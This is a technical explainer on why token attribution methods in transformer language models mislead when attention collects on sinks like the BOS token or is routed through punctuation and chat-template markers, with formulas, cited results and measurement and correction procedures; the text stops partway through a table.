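# Why token attribution fails when evidence is spread out or routed through formatting tokens, and how to detect and correct it

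## What token attribution measures and the three ways it can go wrong

Token attribution is a group of techniques for explaining a language model's output in terms of its input. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. An attribution method gives each input token, or each longer passage, a score meant to express how much it influenced a particular output. People use these scores to find the passage that led to a statement, to look for bias, and to test whether a model's explanation of its own reasoning is accurate.

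Token attribution measures how tokens influence a model's output, and influence is usually defined by removal. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) counts a set of tokens as influential if removing them would substantially change what the model generates. Tokens can be influential without supporting the generated statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the search for causes contributive attribution and the search for support corroborative attribution. Token attribution is contributive. If a model misreads a sentence in a news article and writes something false, a contributive method should return the misread sentence, while a corroborative method may return nothing because nothing in the article supports the claim.

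### Formatting tokens

Much of the text a model receives is added automatically. Many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the input, and BERT, an older model, uses a separator token to mark where a segment ends. Chat models add many more. As Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains, a chat still reaches the model as a single token sequence, and a template inserts control tokens to mark who is speaking. These tokens differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B puts a role marker before each message.

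The Llama 4 format in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* puts a marker at the start of the prompt, a pair of markers around each role name, and a marker at the end of a turn. A one-line system prompt followed by a one-line question therefore includes nine special markers, three role names and some blank lines that the user didn't type. Formatting tokens are tokens with little meaning of their own: such markers, punctuation, newlines, separators and the BOS token. The network processes them exactly as it processes words.

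A template usually inserts the special tokens, so code that then tokenizes the finished text can insert them a second time. Hugging Face warns that this hurts performance. It also means that attribution scores describe a prompt the model never received in use.

### How an attention head moves information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. This vector starts as the token's embedding, which is the vector the model has learned for that token. In each layer, attention heads add information from other positions, and a feed-forward network adds the result of a computation on that position alone. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final vector at the last position.

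In slightly simplified form, the account in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, has one head at position $i$ compute

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O .$$

The head multiplies the residual stream at position $i$ by a learned matrix to get a query $q_i$. Two other learned matrices turn the residual stream at each position $j$ into a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The dot product of the query and key measures how well they match, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. The softmax function, written out on the left, converts the matches into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The head then scales each value vector by its weight, adds the results, and uses the matrix $W_O$ to write the sum back into the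 residual stream. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) still uses this equation, leaving aside normalization and positional encoding.

Because the weights sum to 1, a head cannot assign zero weight everywhere. If there are three positions and all match the query equally badly, each gets a weight of 1/3, just as if all three had matched it perfectly. A position's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector, which the weight multiplies. A weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5, over five times as long as the 0.09 from a weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1. These are the lengths before multiplication by $W_O$, which can stretch or shrink either vector.

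The sums run only over $j \le i$ because of the causal mask, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes the resulting table of attention weights as lower triangular. The BOS token has nothing before it, so its residual stream is the same whatever text follows. A comma can hold information about the clause before it but not the clause after it. The chat marker that opens the model's turn comes after the question, so it can hold information from all of it.

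Information can also travel in hops. A head in an early layer may copy something from a noun to a comma, and a head in a later layer may copy it from the comma to the last position. So after the first layer, a head reading from a position picks up more than the token printed there. This is easy to forget because heat maps show scores over the printed words.

### Four families of attribution

**Attention weights** are the cheapest source of scores, because the model has computed them anyway. The simplest method averages the weight that the output position $n$ gives to token $i$ over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer:

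$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{\ell h}_{n i}.$$

Attention rollout is meant to trace how information moves between tokens across layers. It multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, $\tilde A^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)} \tilde A^{(\ell-1)}$, usually after adjusting them for the residual stream. Rollout and raw attention weights both leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attention-based scores were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

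**Gradients** measure how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Write $f(x)$ for the score of the output under study and $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$. Gradient times input is

$$\tau_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i .$$

The trouble is that a function can be flat at the input after having risen on the way there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ it climbs from 0 to 1, yet its gradient at $x=2$ is zero, and so is the attribution. Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

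$$\tau_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x-x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The method requires 20 to 300 gradient computations and choosing a baseline, which for text is often a zero embedding that corresponds to no word.

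**Relevance propagation** starts from the output's logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability, and passes it backward through the network. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, state the conservation rule behind it: the relevance in every layer sums to the same logit. (Bias terms absorb a little in practice.) In a linear layer, neuron $i$ receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed,

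$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j ,$$

where $z_i w_{ij}$ is its contribution to neuron $j$, $z_j$ the total there, and $\varepsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero. Attention is harder, because it multiplies weights by values and a product has no obvious division of credit. One variant holds the attention weights constant and sends everything through the values. Another, AttnLRP, gives each factor half. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that halving makes the answer depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the bracketing (2 × 3) × 4 yields shares of 6, 6 and 12, and 2 × (3 × 4) yields 12, 6 and 6. In their experiments with BERT on movie reviews, the constant-weight variant agreed better with actual removal of single tokens, although AttnLRP does better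 on tests that insert or delete tokens in order of score.

**Removal** puts the definition of influence into practice. The leave-one-out score is

$$\tau_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

the fall in the output's score when token or passage $i$ is missing. It needs one run of the model per token. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding $i$ over every possible set $S$ of other tokens:

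$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ tokens, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. Exact computation needs $2^d$ evaluations, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 tokens, so practitioners sample instead.

A linear surrogate model is a cheaper route. It removes random subsets of the input, records the output each time, and fits

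$$\hat f(v) = b + \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad v_i = 1 \text{ if passage } i \text{ stays, } 0 \text{ if not.}$$

The weights $w_i$ serve as scores. ContextCite fits them with a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, because a generated statement usually depends on a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

These methods often disagree about the same output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement arises without any error, because explanations can measure the output against different baselines. For example, for $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each input ½ from the baseline (0, 0), but gives the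 first input 0 and the second 1 from the baseline (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heat map means little until its maker states them.

### Faithfulness and how removal tests it

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would lead them to distrust the wrong answers, even though every explanation would be false. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than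 the model will fail on some inputs.

The distinction matters a good deal for formatting tokens. A heat map that peaks on a comma looks implausible, but we need an experiment to tell whether the model relied on something stored at the comma.

Two metrics test faithfulness by removal. The first, top-k drop, takes the $k$ sources (tokens or passages) with the highest scores, removes them together, and measures the fall in the log-probability of the original output $Y$ given the input $X$:

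$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k).$$

A drop of 3 in natural log-probability means the output has become about twenty times less probable. If one method's sources produce a larger drop than another's, it has found the more important sources. No method can beat leave-one-out at $k=1$, because it tests the removal of every single source. At $k=2$ another method can beat it, because the two sources with the largest individual drops may not be the pair that causes the largest drop when removed together.

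The linear datamodeling score looks at the whole list of scores. An experimenter removes $m$ random subsets of sources, recording the actual probability $f(v^{(j)})$ of the original output each time. For each subset the predicted effect is the sum of the scores $\tau$ of the sources that remain. The metric is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two series:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v^{(1)}),\dots,f(v^{(m)})\},\ \{\tau\cdot v^{(1)},\dots,\tau\cdot v^{(m)}\}\big).$$

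A value of 1 means the scores rank all the removals correctly, and 0 means they predict nothing about the order.

Both metrics are biased. Text with parts removed can be unlike anything in the training data, and the probability may fall for that reason alone, a problem Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised about removing pixels from images. The linear datamodeling score also makes its predictions by adding up scores, so a list of scores can only do well on it by capturing effects that roughly add up. Still, both metrics check claims about the model against the model's behaviour, which human ratings of heat maps don't do.

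### Three failures that look alike

**Attention sinks.** Suppose an attention head specialises in copying names from earlier in the text. The sentence "The train leaves at nine" has no names to copy, but the head's attention weights must still sum to 1. At "nine", it puts 0.95 of that weight on the BOS token, whose value vector is close to zero. The head contributes almost nothing, yet an attention map shows the BOS token as the most important part of the input. Such a token is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink by the mismatch between how much attention a token receives and how little it contributes, so high attention alone is not enough. First tokens and delimiters are often sinks.

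**Information can be routed through another position.** In "Maria sold the boat, and later regretted it," early heads may store information about who did what at the comma's position, and a later head may read it there when the model is asked who felt regret. The comma then gets high attention, and its value vector carries this information. The attention map describes the later head correctly. It misleads only when someone reads it as showing which word supplied the evidence, because the evidence came from "Maria" and only passed through the comma.

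Activation patching can distinguish the two cases. The experimenter runs the model on a second sentence that begins with "Peter", takes the activation at the comma from that run, and inserts it into the run with "Maria". If the answer shifts toward Peter, the comma held the name. If the comma is a true sink, the swap should change almost nothing. Deleting the comma is a worse test because the model may gather the same information at "and" instead.

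**Redundant or joint evidence.** A heat map rests on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify without endorsing it. Redundant and joint evidence both break this assumption. In "The film was dreadful, truly awful", either "dreadful" or "awful" is enough for a verdict of "negative", so removing just one changes little and leave-one-out gives both a score near zero. In "Tom is taller than Ann, and Ann is taller than Sue", a model needs both halves to conclude that Tom is taller than Sue, so leave-one-out credits each half with the full effect. By contrast, linear attribution underestimates tokens that matter only in combination, according to Bau Lab's course notes *Week 7*.

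The first two failures mainly affect methods that interpret what happens at a position inside the network. Methods that remove input words largely avoid them, since deleting "Maria" also deletes whatever information about her the comma would have carried. Routing also affects monitors that apply an activation probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations) to each token in turn, because the probe may respond at the comma but not at the words that caused the response. Redundant and joint evidence is a problem for every family of methods, because one number per token can't show whether either of two tokens would be enough or both are needed.

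Confusing these failures leads to the wrong repair. If an analyst treats every peak on punctuation as a sink and blanks out the formatting tokens, they will erase the only visible trace of how the model reached its answer in the sentence about Maria. An analyst who mistakes a sink for a token that routes information will search for source words that do not exist. A near-zero leave-one-out score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the input makes the same point twice.

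The first step is to measure the model's attention sinks, which can absorb so much attention that nothing else is visible, and correct the scores for them. Formatting tokens that still score high after the correction may be routing information, which patching can test. The next step is to test for redundancy by removing groups of words. This comes after the routing test because an attention-based list of candidate words will omit those whose information passed through a comma until someone has traced them. The last step is to check the finished explanation against removals that were not used to produce it.

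## How to measure attention parked on uninformative tokens

Researchers saw this pattern in BERT several years before it had a name. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Each passage had two paragraphs, each followed by a separator token. If attention were spread evenly, the two separator tokens would receive about 1/64 of the total, but in layers 6 to 10 they received more than half.

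Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to a separator is a no-op, an operation that does nothing, for cases where a head's usual function doesn't apply. In one head in layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. They also found evidence against routing, in which separators would collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. To build that summary, heads at a separator's own position would have to attend widely to the passage, but they put over 90% of their attention on the separators themselves.

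Gradients also provide good evidence for the no-op hypothesis. They measure how much BERT's training loss would change with a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onward, where attention to separators becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small, so slightly more or less of it hardly affects the output. But because gradients describe only small changes, they can't show what would happen if someone removed the separators altogether.

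### Sinks in models that generate text

The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). In a very long conversation, a program can save memory by keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts that the model's predictions collapse once the first few tokens are dropped, and that keeping just four of them prevents this. Those tokens carry almost no meaning, so the model must depend on them for some reason other than their content. The 2023 paper also trained two models of 160 million parameters, one of them with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training sample. That model could stream with only the sink token kept, while the other needed several initial tokens.

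Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned the pattern into a number. For a text of $T$ tokens, they first average the attention that token $k$ receives in one head:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} a_{ik}.$$

The sum starts at $k$ because earlier positions can't see the token. They then count the share of all heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

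$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\big[\alpha_k^{\ell h} > \epsilon\big].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the first token was a sink in 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL, 92% in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. The text itself matters little, since the figure for Llama 3 8B was still 91% on random strings of tokens. Even a model with 14 million parameters had sinks.

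Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues raise the threshold to 0.8 in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). Su and colleagues report how often the first token receives the largest attention weight, and Rizwan and colleagues cite the average weight on that token in a 15-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with an average weight above 0.3 on the first token | Llama 3 8B | 99% |
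| Heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token | Llama 3.1 8B | 46% |
| Heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token | Llama 3.1 405B | 78% |
| Heads in which the first token gets the largest weight | Llama and other widely used models | 98% |
| Average weight on the first token, all layers | 15-billion-parameter model | 46.7% |
| Average weight on the first token, highest layer | the same model | 83% |

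The first two rows cover closely related models, and much of the gap between their figures probably comes from the threshold. The 78% for the largest Llama is a share of heads, not of attention.

### Why heads put attention where there is nothing to read

If a head is useful only after a certain kind of token, its weights must still sum to 1 everywhere else. If it spreads them evenly, it outputs the average of all the value vectors, which usually isn't zero and adds noise to the residual stream. Putting nearly all the weight on one token avoids this if that token's value vector is very short, because the head then outputs almost nothing. Training can produce this arrangement by giving one token such a value vector and a key that matches almost any query.

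Barbero and colleagues show such a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and otherwise it attends to the BOS token. In their example the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the BOS token the shortest.

Attention sinks form where attending adds little or nothing to a head's output, as Gu and colleagues showed in a training experiment. They gave each head of a small model an extra slot with a learned key and a value vector fixed at zero. The slot became a sink in 73% of heads and the first token in none, and the model predicted as well as before. They then trained models with longer value vectors in the slot. At a length of 20, the slot was a sink in only 1.5% of heads, and the first token was again a sink in 26%.

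Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token separately so that the weights need not sum to 1, cut the share of heads with a first-token sink from 18% to 0.4%. Forcing the sigmoid weights to sum to 1 raised the share to 30%. In a model with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to unnormalized sigmoid cut the share from 45% to 2.5%.

The training task also affects how much attention goes to the first token. Rizwan and colleagues trained tiny models of about a million parameters to look up a value in a string of symbols. Models that had to predict a token at every position put 31.6% of their attention on the first token, compared with 4.9% for models that had to predict only the answer. This fits the no-op hypothesis, because the second group had few positions where a head needed to output nothing. However, the three runs in the first group varied widely (46%,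 9% and 41%).

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention to a sink helps the network as a whole by limiting how much the layers blend the vectors at different positions. Without that limit, the vectors could become too alike to tell apart after many layers. When the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the effect spread much further through the other positions if they left out the BOS token. If they are right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. The Llama 3.1 figures fit this, and so do their own small models, which formed almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens. But the evidence on size is mixed. Of the five model families that Gu and colleagues compared, only one showed clearly more sinks in its larger models.

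### A proof that some tasks require a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, asks whether a model could learn to do without sinks. The proof concerns an artificial task modelled on heads like the one in Gemma. Each sequence begins with a BOS token and contains one trigger token. The model must output zero at every position except the trigger, where it must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding BOS.

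The assumptions are fairly strict. Each token's vector has separate entries that mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary. The remaining entries hold random content from a continuous distribution with bounded density, except that BOS has no content. The model consists of attention layers alone, and its error must be close to zero even in the worst case. Under these conditions, for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is an error level $\eta$ such that every one-layer softmax model with a worst-case error of at most $\eta$ satisfies

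$$a_{i1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the head keeps a noticeable weight on ordinary tokens at some non-trigger position. The output there must be zero, so the head's value matrix must map those tokens to almost zero. Two of these tokens have clearly different content, so the correct averages differ when each is placed just before a trigger. But the value matrix maps both tokens to almost zero, so the model can't get both averages right.

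For models with several layers, the result is weaker and guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions. Ran-Milo also constructs a model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, that solves the task perfectly with no attention on BOS outside the trigger. This confirms that normalization forces the sink. The theorem can't be used to predict where sinks will form in ordinary text, because BOS is the only token without content in this task, whereas real prompts contain many tokens that could play the same role.

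### Massive activations and the circuit in GPT-2

Sinks usually come with a few extremely large entries in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that these entries can be as much as 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama 2 7B, these massive activations occur in two fixed entries of the vector, at the starting token and at the first full stop or newline. Their values stay largely the same whatever the input. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, require the largest entry to exceed 100 in magnitude and be at least 1,000 times the median.

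One huge entry in a position's vector can produce a sink. Before each attention layer, many models divide the vector at each position by the root mean square of its entries. For example, the vector (1000, 2, −1, 1) has a root mean square of about 500, so it becomes roughly (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.002). The three small entries, which could have held information about the text, are now close to zero, so the key and value depend almost entirely on the first entry. The head's key matrix can map that entry to a key that matches most queries, while its value matrix maps it to almost nothing. Measurements in Llama 3 8B by Gu and colleagues are consistent with this. The first token's keys and values are much shorter than average, but its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

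Massive activations hold constants that many models need. When Owen and colleagues set these activations to zero in Llama 2 7B, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text rose from 5.13 to almost 9,000. When they instead set the activations to their average over other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.13, so the model needs the values but doesn't need them to reflect the particular prompt. This dependence varies between models. Setting the activations to zero in Falcon-2-11B raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28.

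*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the origin of one sink in full. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations. In later layers, the key matrices turn those activations into a key that aligns with the query bias, a constant that the head adds to every query. The query at every position therefore matches the key at position 1 strongly, whatever the words are.

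A test of this used 300 texts of 40 tokens each: English sentences, mathematics problems and code. The average weight on position 1 was normally 0.563. Removing the query bias lowered it to 0.251, and giving position 1 the position vector of position 2 lowered it to 0.017. Deleting the first token's embedding left it at 0.561. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on position and almost not at all on the word there. Other architectures lack one or another part of this circuit and still form sinks, so a sink map made for one model shouldn't be used for another.

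### Why the BOS token holds no evidence from the prompt

In a decoder model, the BOS token carries no information about the text that follows it, even if it receives half of all attention. This follows from the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Nothing comes before BOS, so its state is the same for every prompt.

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, measured this in two models that process images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. With $x_s$ for the BOS state on input $s$ and $\bar x$ for its average over $N$ inputs, they computed the dispersion

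$$D = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\lVert x_s - \bar x\rVert}{\lVert \bar x\rVert}.$$

The BOS state's variation across inputs was close to zero in both models. Lifting the mask for BOS in a single layer, so that it could read the whole prompt, made its state vary about as much as an ordinary token's, or more. The input, one of 500, could then be identified from the BOS state in up to 68% of cases in one model and 97% in the other, against a chance level of 0.2%. The mask therefore keeps information about the prompt out of BOS, and the argument that BOS is uninformative fails for any system that alters the mask.

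The *amount* of attention on BOS can still depend on the prompt. In the Gemma head, the weight on BOS drops when an apostrophe appears. An analyst can use that drop to tell whether the head is active, but the information comes from the apostrophe and the position that reads it.

Removal tests can badly overrate an uninformative token. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with BOS always as the first token, then left it out at test time. The loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which makes a typical token about 130 times less probable. A leave-one-out score would therefore rank BOS far above any word in the prompt, even though BOS holds no evidence. An analyst should keep BOS in place during every removal and never count it as a candidate source.

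The same reasoning covers the fixed part of a chat template. A position's state depends only on the tokens up to and including that position, so any markers before the first variable word have the same state in every conversation. But there are three places where the inference doesn't hold:

- In a model that runs without a BOS token, the first token may be a real word. Its state then reflects that word, though nothing after it, and the word can be a sink and a piece of evidence at once.
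- BERT has no causal mask. Its first token and its separators can see the whole text, which is why Clark and colleagues had to check what the separators read.
- A comma, a newline or a later chat marker can see everything before it. High attention there may mean a sink or stored information, and telling them apart takes the patching tests described in a later section.

### Sinks that a first-token measure misses

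Most published figures describe only the first token, which is a reasonable starting point, but a low figure doesn't mean that a model has no sinks. Gu and colleagues trained a model on texts whose first two tokens were random. Its first-token measure was only 1.98%, but the second token was a sink in 14.08% of heads. When they instead put one fixed token in the second or third position during training, the sink formed at that position.

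Repetition also hides a sink. On a text made of one token repeated 64 times, the first-token measure fell to 0.00% in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In these models, identical tokens at the start of a text get identical states, so every copy has massive activations and the attention spreads over all of them, leaving no single token above the threshold. Summing the attention on all tokens with massive activations would have shown where it went.

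Some sinks appear only partway through the network. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, fed long mathematical reasoning texts to models from 11 families. In DeepSeek-14B, the BOS token and two tokens of the chat template were sinks from the early layers on. Three tokens far into the text, at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530, had ordinary states up to layer 22. The feed-forward network in that layer then aligned their states with the BOS state, and the tokens began to attract attention.

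The paper calls these secondary sinks. They usually form on tokens with little meaning, last for between 2 and 22 layers, and receive less attention than BOS. They appear in the middle layers, where attention to BOS is weakest. A broad search found them only in some model families, chiefly Qwen, and not in Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or CodeLlama. They were absent or very weak in small base models and clearer after further training on mathematics, so analysts have more reason to look for them in reasoning models.

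### A measurement procedure

We run the model on a varied set of prompts, in the exact template it receives in use, and save the attention weights for every layer and head. We then compute $\alpha_k$ for *every* token $k$ except the last few, because so few later tokens can attend to those that their averages are unreliable.

Next, choose a threshold. Gu and colleagues picked 0.3 because it was fairly strict and changed little with text length, and they say plainly that there is no principled way to find the best value. They also fix the length, at 64 tokens, when they compare models. The even-split value helps in judging any result. If each position divided its attention equally among the tokens it can see, token $k$ would receive on average

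$$e_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}\frac{1}{i}.$$

For the first of 64 tokens, the even share is 0.074, so a threshold of 0.3 is about four times the even share. Rizwan and colleagues use the simpler value $1/T$. They conclude that their baseline model gives the first token about 30 times an even share at 96 tokens and 97 times at 768. But $1/T$ understates the even share because early positions can attend to only a few tokens. Using the sum above, and leaving out the first position as they do, the ratios are about 7 and 16. This still supports their conclusion that the preference for the first token gets stronger as the text grows, even though its raw share falls from 32% to 13%.

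Su and colleagues describe another rule, under which a token is a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds $\tau$ times the average over tokens, with $\tau$ as high as 1,000. The attention from each position sums to 1, so that average is always 1, and a token in a text of $T$ tokens can receive at most $T$. With $\tau = 1000$, the rule can't find a sink in any text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, so short prompts need a much lower $\tau$.

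Then look for concentration wherever it occurs. The entropy of a head at position $t$,

$$\mathcal{H}_t = -\sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\log a_{ts},$$

is near zero if one token gets nearly all the weight and equals $\log t$ if the weights are even. Suppose a head at position 100 puts 0.95 on a newline and spreads the rest evenly. The first token gets a weight of 0.0005, so a first-token measure finds nothing. The entropy is 0.43, far below the even value of 4.61. For sinks that arise in the middle layers, Wong and colleagues compare each token's state with the BOS state in the same layer and flag those with a cosine similarity above 0.95. It is worth adding up the attention to all flagged tokens too, in case several share it. Report the highest layer next to the average, since one layer can be far worse than the rest.

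Low entropy doesn't prove that a head is idle, because a head that copies "Maria" with a weight of 0.95 has the same entropy as the one on the newline. To separate them, we can compute the length of $v_k W_O$, the token's value vector after the output matrix, and divide it by the median for the other tokens in that head. A ratio far below 1 suggests a sink.

The final check is whether the flagged token's value vector changes when the text before it changes. Applying the dispersion formula to the residual stream isn't ideal here, because a massive activation makes the denominator huge and can hide real variation. It is safer to use the value vectors, which are what heads copy, and to compare their spread across prompts with the spread at ordinary tokens.

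| Value vector of a token with high attention | Across different earlier texts | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Much shorter than the median | Hardly changes | Attention sink |
| Near or above the median | Hardly changes | A constant that the model may need, but no evidence from the text |
| Near or above the median | Changes clearly | Content of the token itself, or information routed there |
| Much shorter than the median | Changes clearly | Undecided until patching shows whether the small contribution matters |

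## How to correct attention-based explanations for sinks

Researchers were debating whether attention weights explain anything before attention sinks were named. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then apply one attention layer. They reasoned that if the weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither held reliably. The rank correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores averaged about 0.3 on film reviews, and on newsgroup posts it was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. When they moved the attention in one negative review from "waste" to "was" and kept the rest of the network fixed, the prediction stayed at 0.01.

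Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the second test. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so swapping in new weights one review at a time doesn't show that any trained network would attend that way. A prediction can also have more than one adequate explanation. They gave the learned weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. Its F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) for detecting diabetes in hospital discharge notes was 0.75 with the learned weights, 0.50 with weights from a rival network trained to attend differently, and 0.40 with equal weights. For anaemia, the rival weights did as well as the learned ones. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that attempts to train such rivals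 for question answering and for inference between sentences failed to make their attention differ.

Jain and Wallace also tested a network that doesn't mix neighbouring words before the attention layer. The correlation between its attention and leave-one-out scores was about 0.375 higher on average. So attention is a better guide to which words matter when each position holds only its own word. In a transformer, this stops being true after the first layer. Sinks add a separate error that is easier to correct.

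### What a sink does to attention rollout

Attention rollout, the product of the attention matrices of successive layers, has to allow for the residual stream. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ASAP*, give the usual form, which averages the heads and mixes each layer half and half with the identity matrix:

$$\tilde A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I .$$

Suppose that in every layer each token after BOS puts 0.8 of its attention on BOS and 0.2 on one content word. Tracing back from the output position, each layer leaves 0.5 of the weight where it was, sends 0.4 to BOS and sends 0.1 to the word. Weight that has reached the word stays there at a rate of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 per layer and loses the rest to BOS. Nothing ever leaves BOS, which can attend only to itself. After $n$ layers the word's share is

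$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} 0.5^{k}\cdot 0.1\cdot 0.6^{\,n-1-k} = 0.6^n - 0.5^n .$$

At $n = 12$ layers, rollout assigns about 0.2% of the attribution to the word and 99.8% to BOS. With 32 layers, the word's share would be less than one ten-millionth. But if the value vector of BOS is zero, everything the heads add to the output comes from the word, so rollout assigns almost all of the attribution to the wrong token.

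Lee and colleagues describe the sink as an attractor that accumulates weight from layer to layer. They use rollout to decide which image tokens a model can discard, and they stop multiplying at the layer where the sink emerges, before all the rows become alike. Discarding tokens this way lowered one image classifier's accuracy by at most 0.47 points, compared with 2.37 points when they used that layer's attention alone. Rollout therefore contains useful information in the early layers, and an analyst who has measured where the sinks start can stop there too.

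### Weighting attention by the vector it moves

The most direct correction is to measure what a head copies from each token instead of how strongly it attends. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector after the output matrix has transformed it:

$$c_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O .$$

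Here $x_j$ is the input to the attention layer at position $j$, $W_V$ is the matrix that produces value vectors, and $b_V$ is a constant that some models add. A head with three tokens to read shows how much this can change:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed vector | Product | Share of the total |
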